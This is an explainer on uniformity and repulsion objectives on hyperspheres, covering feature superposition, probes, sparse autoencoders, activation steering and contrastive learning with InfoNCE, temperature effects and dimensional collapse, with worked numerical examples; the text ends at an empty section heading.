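# Uniformity and repulsion objectives on hyperspheres: their effects on feature geometry, concept extraction and steering

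## Spheres, feature directions and what it means to push vectors apart

A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a vector, which is a list of numbers that specifies a point in a space with one dimension per number. This vector is the input's embedding. Uniformity and repulsion objectives are terms in the training loss (the quantity that training lowers) that push vectors apart. Some act on the embeddings of different inputs, and others act on the network's weights or on directions that stand for concepts. The resulting geometry affects how well the network performs its task. It also matters for finding out which properties of the input the network represents, and for changing the network's behaviour by editing those representations.

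### Unit vectors and chance similarity

Dividing a vector by its length gives a unit vector, which points the same way but has length 1. For example, (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). The unit vectors in d dimensions form the unit hypersphere, which is a circle when d is 2 and an ordinary sphere when d is 3. Unit vectors differ only in direction, and cosine similarity is the usual measure of how close two directions are. For unit vectors it equals the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so pushing them apart means lowering their cosine similarity.

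*Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (Wang and Isola, 2020) collects the reasons for normalising feature vectors to a fixed length. Fixed lengths make training more stable in networks that compute many dot products. A tight cluster on a sphere forms a cap, which a single flat cut can separate from everything else, so a linear classifier can pick the cluster out. The contrastive loss rewards a network for placing matched inputs closer together than unmatched ones, and without normalisation the network could sharpen that contrast just by making every vector longer.

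Claims about repulsion need a baseline for how close two unit vectors are when nothing has pushed them apart. Suppose both point in random directions. Each coordinate is as likely to be negative as positive, so their mean cosine is 0. *Vision Hopfield Memory Networks for Image Recognition* (2026) derives the variance from the fact that the squared coordinates of a unit vector sum to 1. All d coordinates have the same distribution, so each squared coordinate averages 1/d. If we rotate the space so that one vector lies along the first axis, the cosine equals the other vector's first coordinate, so its variance is 1/d.

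The standard deviation is therefore 1/√d, or about 0.06 at d = 256. At 768 dimensions it is 0.036, and *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses three standard deviations, about 0.11, as the threshold for a similarity greater than chance. A cosine of 0.3 is less than one standard deviation from zero in ten dimensions, but almost five standard deviations from zero in 256.

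In a d-dimensional space, at most d directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number that can be almost perpendicular grows exponentially with d. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes this fact central to its account of how networks store information. Because nearly perpendicular directions are so plentiful in high dimensions, a near-zero cosine between two directions is no evidence that training separated them.

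### Feature directions and superposition

Elhage and colleagues treat a network's activations (the vectors it computes at its internal layers) as sums. Each property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", has a direction of its own, and the activation adds up those directions, each multiplied by how strongly its property is present:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

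Here the w's are the feature directions and the f's are the feature values. The best-known example is from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to "queen". The idea that features are directions is a hypothesis with a good deal of support, but it has exceptions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) reviews language models in which the days of the week lie on a circle, which takes two dimensions to describe.

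If there are more features than dimensions, some feature directions must overlap, an arrangement called superposition. Shi and colleagues give a small example with three unit directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that any two have cosine −1/2. When only the first feature is active, with value 1, the dot products with the three directions are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The last two are interference, meaning errors in the readings of absent features caused by a present one. If feature values are never negative, setting every negative result to zero (an operation called ReLU) recovers all three values exactly.

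The trick fails when features occur together. If the first two features are both at 1, each reads as 1/2. If all three are at 1, the directions cancel and the activation is the zero vector, so no reader can distinguish this input from one with no features. These directions are already as far apart as three directions in a plane can be. The code is usable because features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once, and repulsion between the directions cannot substitute for sparsity.

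The total overlap also has a lower bound. For n unit directions in d dimensions, with n larger than d, the squared cosines over all ordered pairs of distinct directions sum to at least n(n − d)/d. For three directions in a plane the bound is 1.5, which the 120-degree arrangement attains. When n is much larger than d, the bound is close to the value for random directions. For 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, the minimum root-mean-square cosine is 0.0352, compared with 0.0361 for random directions. Repulsion among that many directions can therefore reduce the average overlap only slightly below the random level, although it can still separate particular pairs that training has drawn together.

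Interpretability researchers often find neurons (single coordinates of the activation) that respond to several unrelated features, which is easy to confuse with superposition. Overlapping feature directions produce such neurons, but so can rotating perpendicular ones. If two feature directions are each aligned with a neuron and both are rotated by 45 degrees in the plane they span, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions remain perpendicular and no information is lost.

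### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

To train a linear probe, a researcher first chooses a property, then collects a frozen network's activations for inputs with and without it, and fits a linear classifier or regression to those activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the method's rise to studies in the 2010s that tested whether syntactic categories or sentence length could be predicted from a layer's activations. A successful probe shows that the property is linearly readable, but not that the network uses it, since even randomly initialised networks make many functions of the input linearly readable.

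A failed linear probe is also ambiguous, because a nonlinear readout might still recover the feature. If a model stores two rare binary features in opposite directions along a single dimension, the activation is f₁ − f₂. The best linear readout explains half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. With a ReLU, the explained share approaches 100% as the features become rarer.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for feature directions without being given a named property. It converts an activation h into a list z, usually much longer than h, in which only a few entries are active, and then rebuilds the activation as Dz plus a constant. The columns of D, one for each entry of z and usually scaled to length 1, form a dictionary of candidate feature directions. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises or limits activity in z. The idea comes from sparse coding, which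 is decades older than modern networks. The objective doesn't refer to the features the network relies on, so whether the dictionary contains them has to be tested.

Steering changes a model's activations. The additive form replaces an activation h with h′ = h + αv, where v is a unit direction and α sets the strength. A common way to find this direction is to take the mean activation on prompts that express a behaviour and subtract the mean on prompts that suppress it. At the edited layer, the activation's component along any other unit direction u changes by α times the cosine between u and v, so components perpendicular to v stay the same. Later layers then process the edited vector, and this formula alone doesn't determine the side effects there.

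### Isotropy, uniformity and the number of dimensions in use

An "even spread" can mean several different things. The covariance matrix of a set of embeddings records how much they vary in each direction, and its eigenvalues are the variances along a set of perpendicular axes fitted to the embeddings. *IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) defines isotropy as a covariance matrix proportional to the identity, so all the eigenvalues are equal. Uniformity is a stricter condition, which requires regions of equal area on the sphere to contain equal shares of the embeddings. If a quarter of the embeddings are at each of the points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the variance is 1/2 in every direction, so the set is isotropic, but it is not uniform because nearly all of the circle is empty.

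Average cosine similarity, a popular shortcut, measures neither property. If half the embeddings sit at one pole and half at the opposite pole, the average over random pairs is 0, the same as for a uniform sphere, even though all the embeddings lie on one line. Wang and Isola point out that any distribution with mean zero minimises the average dot product. A cloud of embeddings far from the origin, meanwhile, has a high average cosine whatever its shape, and Rudman and colleagues show that subtracting the mean brings the average close to zero without changing the shape. In GPT-2, an early language model, they found mean vectors with entries ranging from −32 to 198, so the "narrow cone" reported for its embeddings is partly due to the mean's distance from the origin.

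The participation ratio turns the eigenvalues into an effective number of dimensions:

(sum of the eigenvalues)² ÷ (sum of the squared eigenvalues)

Eigenvalues of 1, 1 and 1 give a participation ratio of 9/3 = 3, while 1, 0 and 0 give 1. Eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2, although the embeddings vary in all three dimensions. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) calls the measure "softer" than the rank, which counts every nonzero eigenvalue equally. Eigenvalues of 1, 1 and 0 also give 2, so a low participation ratio can mean dimensional collapse, where some dimensions go unused, or merely that one direction dominates. The ratio also can't be used to detect clusters, since the four points above and an evenly filled circle both score 2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) subtracts the mean before computing the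 ratio, because otherwise the mean direction dominates the spectrum.

### Length, examples and directions

Training methods that mention hyperspheres do up to three separate things, and a result about one of them does not transfer to the others.

Fixing the length of vectors puts them on a sphere but doesn't determine where on it they lie, so all the embeddings could coincide at a single point. Normalisation also makes a feature's measured value depend on the other active features, even when their directions are perpendicular. For example, if one of two perpendicular features is active alone with value 1, its measured value after normalisation is still 1. If both are active with value 1, the activation has length √2, and each has a measured value of 0.71 after normalisation.

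Spreading out examples means repelling the embeddings of different inputs, whose final positions depend on which inputs occur and how often. Spreading out directions means repelling vectors in the model or in the tool used to study it, such as the weight vectors of neurons, the columns of an SAE's dictionary, or vectors for named concepts. *Regularizing Neural Networks via Minimizing Hyperspherical Energy* (2019), for instance, concerns repulsion between weights.

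The spread of embeddings and the spread of feature directions are different properties. If two features have perpendicular directions but nine inputs in ten contain only the first, nine embeddings in ten point the same way. Embeddings that fill a circle evenly look the same after any rotation, so their shape alone does not determine which directions carry meaning. When an SAE is trained on activations from a finished model, a penalty that makes its dictionary columns more nearly perpendicular changes the description of the model but not the model itself.

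### What would count as helping or hindering

Three kinds of measurement can help determine whether any of these pressures makes it easier to extract concepts from a network and to steer with them.

One test is whether a method recovers known features. Nobody knows the full set of true features in a trained language model, so researchers build synthetic activations from directions they choose. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with 16,384 random unit directions. One of the benchmark's scores is the average cosine between dictionary columns and the true directions they are paired with. Another measures whether each SAE entry is active on the same inputs as its matching feature.

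Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can reconstruct activations well while recovering few of the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) found that three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while reproducing about 71% of the variance in the activations. The true directions were 3,200 random points on a sphere in 100 dimensions, and the SAEs mostly found the features that fired often. When every feature fired equally often, one design recovered 99.9% of the directions and another 0.03%, even though the spread of the directions was the same for both. The choice of extraction method can therefore matter far more than geometry. On real activations, SAEs whose directions or activity patterns were constrained to random values scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. A higher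 score of this kind therefore doesn't show that a training method has made the features easier to find.

Another measurement is stability, meaning whether a second training run from a different random start finds the same directions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 entries on the language model Llama 3 8B and found that different runs shared only 30% of their features. Part of this disagreement may be less serious than it sounds. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report that the unstable features contribute little individually and together occupy low-dimensional subspaces that reappear across runs, though each run divides them into different directions.

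Some direct evidence links the spacing of dictionary directions to stability. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable when 64 entries were active per input, 56% at 128 and almost none at 256. How crowded a direction was by its neighbours predicted its stability with a score of 0.81 to 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is a correlation within ordinary SAEs, so it does not establish that forcing the directions apart would make them more stable. Agreement between runs can also be an artefact. Shi and colleagues describe one type of dictionary whose reported stability came from giving every run the same starting point.

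The remaining measurement is of steering's side effects. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open-weight language models towards one behaviour at a time and had another model score the outputs on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale. Random steering directions moved the scores by about 0.007.

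Overlap between directions explains little of these effects, so repelling the directions is not an obvious remedy. Cosine similarity accounted for at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best alternative similarity measure for 23%. Part of the reason is that cosine is the same in both directions, while the effects of steering can differ. In one model, steering towards thoroughness increased the disclosure of uncertainty, but steering towards disclosure of uncertainty reduced thoroughness. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had opposite signs, and no single measure of similarity can predict both effects. Ong and colleagues also tested a safety check that practitioners use, which is to confirm that a steering direction has a low cosine with the direction for refusing requests. The cosine showed no positive correlation with how much steering changed refusals.

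## Contrastive learning as attraction plus repulsion

Contrastive learning is the best-known way of spreading out examples on a sphere. It trains an encoder, the network that turns inputs into embeddings, using pairs of inputs instead of labels. A positive pair is two inputs that should have similar embeddings, such as two random crops of one photograph, a photograph and its caption, or a question and a passage that answers it. A negative pair is two inputs drawn independently, usually from the same training batch. Training pulls the embeddings of positive pairs together and pushes those of negative pairs apart. Google still used this method to train *Gemini Embedding 2* (2026), which embeds text, images, audio and video. Its contrastive loss uses the other items in the batch as negatives.

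### The InfoNCE loss

The standard loss is InfoNCE, short for information noise-contrastive estimation. Take one input, called the anchor, together with one positive and M negatives. Write s₊ for the cosine similarity between the anchor and the positive, and s₁ to s_M for its similarities to the negatives. Then

loss = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) ÷ (exp(s₊/τ) + exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(s_M/τ)) ]

The fraction is the probability of picking the positive out of all M + 1 candidates by similarity alone. The temperature τ is a positive number that sets how sharply this probability depends on similarity. If the positive has cosine 0.8, two negatives have cosines 0.5 and 0, and τ is 0.2, the probability is 0.81 and the loss is 0.22. The 2018 paper that introduced InfoNCE had no temperature, as *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss* (2026) points out, but later work added one.

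The logarithm of a fraction is a difference, so the loss is −s₊/τ plus the logarithm of the denominator. The first part falls as the positive moves closer, and the second falls as the negatives move away. The positive also appears in the denominator, but with many negatives its share there becomes negligible. Wang and Isola proved that as M grows, the average loss minus log M approaches

−(1/τ) × mean of f(x)·f(y) over positive pairs + mean over x of log[ mean over x′ of exp(f(x)·f(x′)/τ) ]

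where f(x) is the embedding of x, and x′ is an independently drawn input. The gap from this limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√M. The attraction term is lowest only when the two members of every positive pair coincide. The repulsion term is lowest only when the embeddings are uniform on the sphere, provided that some encoder can achieve this.

*A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) shows that the repulsion term becomes less strict if we also assume that the representation follows a Gaussian distribution. With a very large batch, InfoNCE then equals an attraction term plus a term that rewards only isotropy, because a Gaussian has no cluster structure to penalise.

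### Two measures and four points on a circle

Wang and Isola turned the two terms into separate measures, both of which are better when lower:

alignment = mean of ‖f(x) − f(y)‖² over positive pairs

uniformity = log of the mean of exp(−t‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²) over random pairs

The number t sets how quickly the penalty fades with distance. For unit vectors u and v, −t‖u − v‖² = 2t(u·v) − 2t, so the uniformity measure weights pairs as InfoNCE does at temperature τ = 1/(2t), which is 0.25 for the common choice t = 2. The measure takes the logarithm after averaging over anchors, whereas InfoNCE takes it before, but the uniform distribution minimises both.

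Four points on a circle show how the measure treats clusters. If they sit at the corners of a square and t is 2, four of the six pairs are neighbours at squared distance 2, each contributing exp(−4) = 0.0183. The other two pairs are opposite corners at squared distance 4, each contributing exp(−8) = 0.0003. The mean is 0.0123, and its logarithm is −4.40.

If two points instead sit at one pole and two at the opposite pole, the two coincident pairs contribute 1 each, and the four pairs that span the circle contribute almost nothing. The mean is 0.334 and the score is −1.10, much worse than the square's, although the two clusters are as far apart as they can be. The average squared distance is 2.67 in both arrangements, so the difference in score comes from the exponential, which puts nearly all the penalty on the closest pairs.

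Moving the two points at each pole 60 degrees apart improves the score to −3.08, which recovers most of what was lost by clustering them. The measure therefore penalizes tight clusters heavily but moderate grouping only mildly.

Scores are comparable only between sets with similar numbers of points and dimensions. Four points on a circle can all be far apart, but many points can't. An evenly filled circle scores −1.58, while an evenly filled sphere in 128 dimensions, where random directions are nearly perpendicular, scores −3.94.

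### The experiments of 2020

Wang and Isola tested the measures on 523 encoders, which were small by today's standards. They trained 306 on STL-10 (photographs in ten classes), 64 on NYU-Depth-V2 (indoor scenes with depth readings), 45 on ImageNet-100 (a hundred classes of ImageNet photographs) and 108 on sentences from BookCorpus. They varied the loss, temperature, batch size and number of dimensions, then fitted classifiers or depth predictors to the frozen features. The encoders that performed best had low values on both measures.

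To test whether this correlation was causal, they took an STL-10 encoder trained at a poor temperature of 2.5 and continued training it to improve alignment, uniformity or both. Improving only one made the other worse and lowered accuracy, while improving both raised accuracy steadily. When they weighted alignment far above uniformity in training, the encoder mapped every input to the same point.

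Replacing InfoNCE with a weighted sum of the two measures worked well for images. Accuracy rose from 80.46% to 81.15% on STL-10 and from 72.80% to 74.60% on ImageNet-100, but barely changed on the full ImageNet, going from 67.5% to 67.69%. On text, accuracy fell from 77.51% to 73.76% at judging whether film reviews were positive, and from 83.86% to 80.95% on product reviews. The sentence method differed from the image methods in several ways, including a separate encoder for each sentence of a pair, so text itself may not be the reason for the drop. Still, the result is evidence against treating the two measures as a full substitute for InfoNCE.

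### How temperature weights the nearest negatives

InfoNCE pushes harder on negatives that are closer to the anchor. Wang and Liu (2020) derived the size of each push from the gradient in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*. The push on a negative with cosine s to the anchor is proportional to exp(s/τ), and the pull on the positive equals the sum of all the pushes. A negative at cosine 0.9 therefore receives 2.2 times the push of one at 0.1 when τ = 1, 55 times when τ = 0.2, and about 92,000 times when τ = 0.07.

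Both extremes of τ work badly. As τ approaches zero, only the nearest negative matters, and only if it is closer to the anchor than the positive is. Wang and Liu found that a model trained on this limiting loss learned nothing useful. As τ goes to infinity, the loss pushes every negative equally, so repulsion only lowers the average cosine, which any distribution with mean zero already minimises.

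Between the extremes, high temperatures produce tight clusters of similar inputs, even though every negative pair repels at every temperature and the closest pairs repel most. Kukleva, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Temperature Schedules for Self-Supervised Contrastive Methods on Long-Tail Data*, explain this by summing the repulsion from all negatives. Suppose an anchor has a thousand negatives at cosine 0.1 for each one at 0.9. At τ = 0.07, the near negative outweighs the thousand distant ones combined by a factor of 92. At τ = 1, the distant ones combined outweigh the near one by a factor of about 450. At high temperatures, training therefore lowers the loss mainly by widening the gaps between groups, which compresses each group despite the repulsion inside it.

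Raising the temperature usually makes embeddings less uniform, with an exception at very low temperatures. *On the Efficacy of Small Self-Supervised Contrastive Models without Distillation Signals* (2021) found the usual pattern in a small model, but in a large one, raising the temperature between 0.01 and 0.1 made the embeddings more uniform. Temperatures that low may be so close to the useless zero-temperature limit that the usual trade-off no longer holds.

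### The uniformity-tolerance dilemma

Contrastive training has no labels, so two photographs of different dogs count as a negative pair. Such pairs, called false negatives, tend to be among an anchor's nearest neighbours, where a low temperature concentrates the repulsion. Wang and Liu named the resulting conflict the uniformity-tolerance dilemma. A low temperature spreads the embeddings evenly but separates items that share a meaning, while a high temperature leaves such items together but crowds all the embeddings into part of the sphere.

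They defined tolerance as the mean cosine between embeddings of the same class. They measured it together with uniformity and the accuracy of a linear classifier fitted to the frozen network. At t = 2, the uniformity scores fit a sphere of roughly a hundred dimensions. CIFAR-10 in the table is a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Training loss | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 uniformity | CIFAR-10 tolerance | ImageNet-100 accuracy |
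|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE, τ = 0.07 | 79.75% | −3.86 | 0.04 | 71.53% |
| InfoNCE, τ = 0.3 | 83.27% | −3.60 | 0.18 | 75.10% |
| InfoNCE, τ = 0.7 | 82.69% | −3.17 | 0.33 | 69.03% |
| InfoNCE, τ = 1.0 | 82.21% | −2.96 | 0.37 | 63.57% |
| Equal push on all negatives | 74.83% | −1.68 | 0.61 | 48.09% |
| Equal push on the nearest 4,095 only | 84.84% | −3.85 | 0.03 | 74.31% |

With InfoNCE, accuracy peaked at a temperature of 0.2 or 0.3 on all four datasets tested. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered accuracy by one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and by more than eleven on ImageNet-100, perhaps because a hundred classes need more room than ten.

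The last row of the table shows the result of pushing equally on the nearest 4,095 negatives and ignoring the rest. This gave the best CIFAR-10 accuracy, five points higher than at τ = 0.07, even though the embeddings were as uniform and the classes as loose. Low tolerance therefore can't by itself explain the poor result at 0.07. Part of the problem is that tolerance measures how close members of a class are to one another but not how close they are to other classes. Wang and Liu note that cosines between different classes fell too.

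A tolerance of 0.03 also leaves class structure that a linear probe can use, even though any two members of a class look almost unrelated. The mean cosine within a class equals the squared length of the class's average embedding, so that average has length 0.17. Class members are therefore shifted by 0.17, on average, along a shared direction. In 128 dimensions, this shift is about two standard deviations of the cosine between random vectors.

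### Remedies

Several remedies vary the temperature. Kukleva and colleagues studied datasets in which some classes have a hundred times as many images as others. They argue that grouping helps common classes, whereas the few images in a rare class need to stay distinguishable from their neighbours, most of which belong to other classes. Their schedule moves the temperature back and forth between 0.1 and 1.0 along a cosine curve during training. With SimCLR, a standard contrastive method for images, the schedule raised the accuracy of a linear probe fitted to a few labelled examples from 68.29% to 71.86% on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10. In a separate comparison, drawing the temperature at random raised accuracy from 68.89% to 70.26%, while the cosine schedule raised it to 72.31%. The gain from random temperatures supports their view that the benefit comes from alternating between coarse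 and fine distinctions.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning*, instead raise the temperature as positive pairs grow closer, reasoning that a better-trained encoder's nearest negatives are more likely to be false negatives. Their full method improved SimCLR on ImageNet from 61.9% to 64.3%, but it also reweights the loss to compensate for gradients that shrink when there are few negatives. In separate tests with a larger batch, the baseline scored 64.0%, the adaptive temperature alone 64.9%, reweighting alone 65.0%, and the two together 65.2%. Adding the adaptive temperature to reweighting therefore gained only 0.2 points.

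*TeMo* (Duka, Schiele and colleagues, 2026), the newest scheme, gives each pair its own temperature. It rescales the cosine between two items to a number s between 0 and 1, then sets the temperature to a minimum plus a constant times √s. More similar pairs get higher temperatures, which weakens the repulsion between them. Training starts with ordinary InfoNCE and shifts gradually to the new loss, because similarities from an untrained encoder are unreliable. On models that embed images and text together, TeMo beat earlier temperature schemes at retrieval and classification. Wang and Liu also report gains, but their best CIFAR-10 loss repels only near neighbours, so weakening that repulsion can't be the only way to get useful features.

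Developers of large embedding models more often keep the repulsion strong and remove suspected false negatives from it. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) uses a temperature of 0.02, at which a negative with a cosine similarity 0.1 higher is repelled 148 times as strongly. During its first training stage, it also masks the false negatives it detects. *RzenEmbed* (2025) drops any negative whose similarity to the positive exceeds a threshold. Such filters exempt from repulsion only items that the model already embeds close together, so they can preserve a cluster more easily than create one.

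Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *EmbeddingGemma 2*, mask only exact duplicates. They also dropped their previous model's extra weighting of hard negatives because it amplified noisy positive pairs. To spread the embeddings out, they add a second term, the mean squared dot product between random pairs. This term penalizes clusters less than the uniformity measure does. Its minimum average over a large set is 1/d, reached both by points spread evenly over the sphere and by d equally large clusters, each collapsed to a single point, at perpendicular positions.

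### Clusters and the limits of uniformity

The InfoNCE loss does not depend on which images are neighbours. Wang and Liu observe that if two images swap places on the sphere, together with their augmentations (the randomly altered copies that serve as positives), the loss stays the same. Suppose the four corners of the square are embeddings of two cats and two dogs. The loss is −4.40 whether the cats occupy neighbouring or opposite corners, but a linear probe for "cat" fails when they are opposite, because no straight line then separates them from the dogs.

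Semantic clusters must therefore come from the encoder and the choice of positive pairs. In *InfoNCE Loss Provably Learns Cluster-Preserving Representations*, Parulekar, Collins and colleagues (2023) make this precise for a simplified encoder whose outputs are corners of a hypercube. They assume that the encoder can't split a cluster, such as all images of dogs, without also separating some image from its own augmentations. If the encoder can also spread the clusters evenly over the corners, minimising InfoNCE maps all images in a cluster to the same corner and distributes the clusters uniformly. They show that no such guarantee is possible for an arbitrarily powerful encoder, which could separate any two images without worsening alignment.

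Even when clusters survive, the distances between them may be misleading. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) assumes that hidden factors generate the data. If positive pairs can differ in every factor, with small differences more common than large ones, minimising InfoNCE recovers the geometry of the factors up to a rotation or reflection. But augmentations such as cropping leave some factors fixed, such as the species of an animal in a photograph, and a distorted geometry can then achieve a strictly lower loss than the true one. More data does not remove this problem, so the encoder's architecture has to favour the right geometry.

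Attraction also keeps real embeddings from being uniform. Perfect alignment gives all crops of a photograph the same embedding, so a finite training set yields a finite number of points, which can't fill a sphere. Wang and Isola add that if the data vary in fewer ways than the sphere has dimensions, it may be impossible for any encoder to cover the sphere. Attraction and repulsion also conflict in practice, because an encoder that responds similarly to similar inputs can't easily push two photographs of dogs apart without separating crops of the same photograph. Consistent with this, Wang and Liu found that positive pairs were further apart at low temperatures, where repulsion between neighbours is strongest. Training settles where attraction between crops balances repulsion between photographs, which leaves the embeddings unevenly spread and sometimes leaves whole dimensions unused.

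## Dimensional collapse in spite of repulsion

Contrastive training can leave some embedding dimensions unused, even though repulsion between negatives should spread the embeddings into those dimensions to move them further apart. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*. They trained SimCLR on ImageNet for 100 epochs, then computed the singular values of the covariance matrix of its 128-dimensional embeddings of the validation images. Some were practically zero. Repulsion had kept the embeddings from shrinking to a single point, but they varied almost entirely within a subspace.

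To explain this, Jing and colleagues analyse two linear networks trained with InfoNCE. In both, augmentation adds random noise to the input, and the embeddings are not scaled to length 1.

### Augmentations stronger than the data

The simpler network has one layer, so the embedding is z = Wx, where W is the matrix of weights. If training takes very small steps, W changes at the rate

dW/dt = W(Σ₀ − Σ₁)

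Here Σ₀ comes from repulsion and is the covariance of the differences between separate inputs, while Σ₁ comes from attraction and is the covariance of the differences between two versions of the same input. Both give the most weight to the pairs that the loss currently acts on most strongly.

The network's response to each eigenvector of Σ₀ − Σ₁ grows or shrinks exponentially at a rate equal to the eigenvalue, if Σ₀ and Σ₁ are held fixed. Suppose that along one eigenvector, separate inputs have variance 1 and augmented copies have variance 1.5. The eigenvalue is −0.5, so after 10 units of time the response has fallen to exp(−5), or 0.7% of its original size. Responding to this direction would spread augmented copies more than it separates different inputs, so training lowers the loss by shrinking the response toward zero.

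Jing and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with 16 input dimensions and noise in eight of them, where strong noise drove singular values of W towards zero. The model is a partial account at best, because Σ₀ and Σ₁ change during training in practice, and a nonlinear network may be able to separate noise from content when a linear one can't.

### Why extra layers favour low rank

When the noise is weaker than the data in every direction, a single linear layer keeps them all. A network with two layers, z = W₂W₁x, still drifts towards low rank. Jing and colleagues prove that the layers line up during training, so that each direction in which the first layer writes its output becomes a direction that the second layer reads. Let s₁ and s₂ be the factors by which the two layers stretch one such direction. They grow at the rates

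ds₁/dt = λs₁s₂² and ds₂/dt = λs₂s₁²

where λ is positive and measures how far the data outweigh the noise. If s₁ and s₂ are equal, their product s grows at the rate 2λs², so a direction that is already strong grows faster even in relative terms.

If the products for two equally informative directions start at 0.1 and 0.01, the weaker one will have reached only 0.011 by the time the stronger one reaches 1. In a one-layer network, both would have grown tenfold, so the weaker one would have reached 0.1.

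Weak directions collapse in this model because the others outgrow them, not because they shrink. This kind of collapse is therefore a matter of degree that depends on how training starts and how long it lasts. The model doesn't scale embeddings to length 1, but doing so would not obviously help, since it preserves the ratios between each embedding's components.

### The projection head

SimCLR and most of its successors add a small network after the encoder, called a projection head or projector, and apply the loss to its output. They train the two together and then discard the head. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), which introduced SimCLR, reports that a nonlinear head improved accuracy by more than ten percentage points over no head, and by three over a linear one. Accuracy was also more than ten points higher with the layer before the head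 than with the head's output.

Jing and colleagues found that the projection head protects the encoder from collapse. Without a head, the encoder's 2,048-dimensional output lost many of its dimensions. They then tried several linear substitutes for the head and tested each encoder with a linear probe on ImageNet.

| Between the encoder and the loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two-layer nonlinear head | 66.5% |
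| DirectCLR: a fixed part of the encoder's output | 62.7% |
| Fixed low-rank linear head | 62.3% |
| Trainable linear head | 61.1% |
| Orthogonal linear head | 52.2% |
| Nothing | 51.5% |

DirectCLR, the paper's own method, has no projection head and passes only a fixed subset of the encoder's output coordinates to the loss. An orthogonal head is a rotation or reflection, which leaves every cosine unchanged, so it should do no better than having no head, and it does only slightly better. The heads that discard dimensions do better than the trainable linear head. This fits the theory, which predicts that a trained linear head would tend towards low rank anyway.

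Coordinates that the loss doesn't use still end up useful because the encoder is a ResNet-50, an image network in which each block adds its output to its input. The training signal enters through a few coordinates and spreads to all of them on its way back through the last block. It therefore trains the block's whole input, which the network then copies to the output. The last block thus acts as a nonlinear head, though Jing and colleagues say their theory doesn't fully explain why a nonlinear head prevents collapse.

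Newer measurements show more precisely where the collapse occurs. *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Manna, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) compared the last two layers of encoders trained with and without a projection head on three image datasets. Without a head, the last layer collapsed, while the spectrum of the layer before it hardly changed. With a head, the low eigenvalues appeared in the head's last layer. Rank falls where the loss is applied, and adding a head moves that point out of the encoder and into the head, which is discarded after training.

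Manna and colleagues criticise DirectCLR for relying on toy examples and for leaving some outputs untrained. Their alternative adds a penalty that pushes the last layer's weight vectors to be perpendicular to each other and of length 1. This improved SimCLR by more than a point on ImageNet-100. Here, a penalty on the weights helps keep the examples spread out.

Xue, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning*, explain why the layer before the head keeps more dimensions than the head's output. In a two-layer linear network trained with a related contrastive loss, the singular values of the whole network are the squares of those of the first layer. If the first layer scales two features of variance 1 by 1 and 0.5, their variances are 1 and 0.25 before the head and 1 and 0.0625 after it, so the participation ratio falls from 1.47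 to 1.12. With nonlinear layers, a feature can be present before the head and absent after it.

In the analysis by Xue and colleagues, the earlier layer is better to read when a later task needs a feature that the augmentations disturb, or one that was unusually weak or strong in the training data. In other cases, the head's output can be easier to learn from because it gives the relevant feature more weight.

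Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck* that a good projection head filters out whatever the contrastive objective doesn't need. But narrowing the output alone doesn't reproduce the benefit. When Manna and colleagues trained without a head, they got 49.4% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 312 of the 512 output coordinates fixed at zero, compared with 52.5% with only 32 fixed.

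Anyone who extracts concepts from a contrastive model therefore has to report which layer the concepts come from. The choice of layer matters well beyond SimCLR's small head. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang et al., 2025) trained a two-billion-parameter model contrastively on images, videos and captions, and found the model's best features for language and spatial tasks in intermediate layers, at a different depth for each task.

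### Why the uniformity measure barely changes

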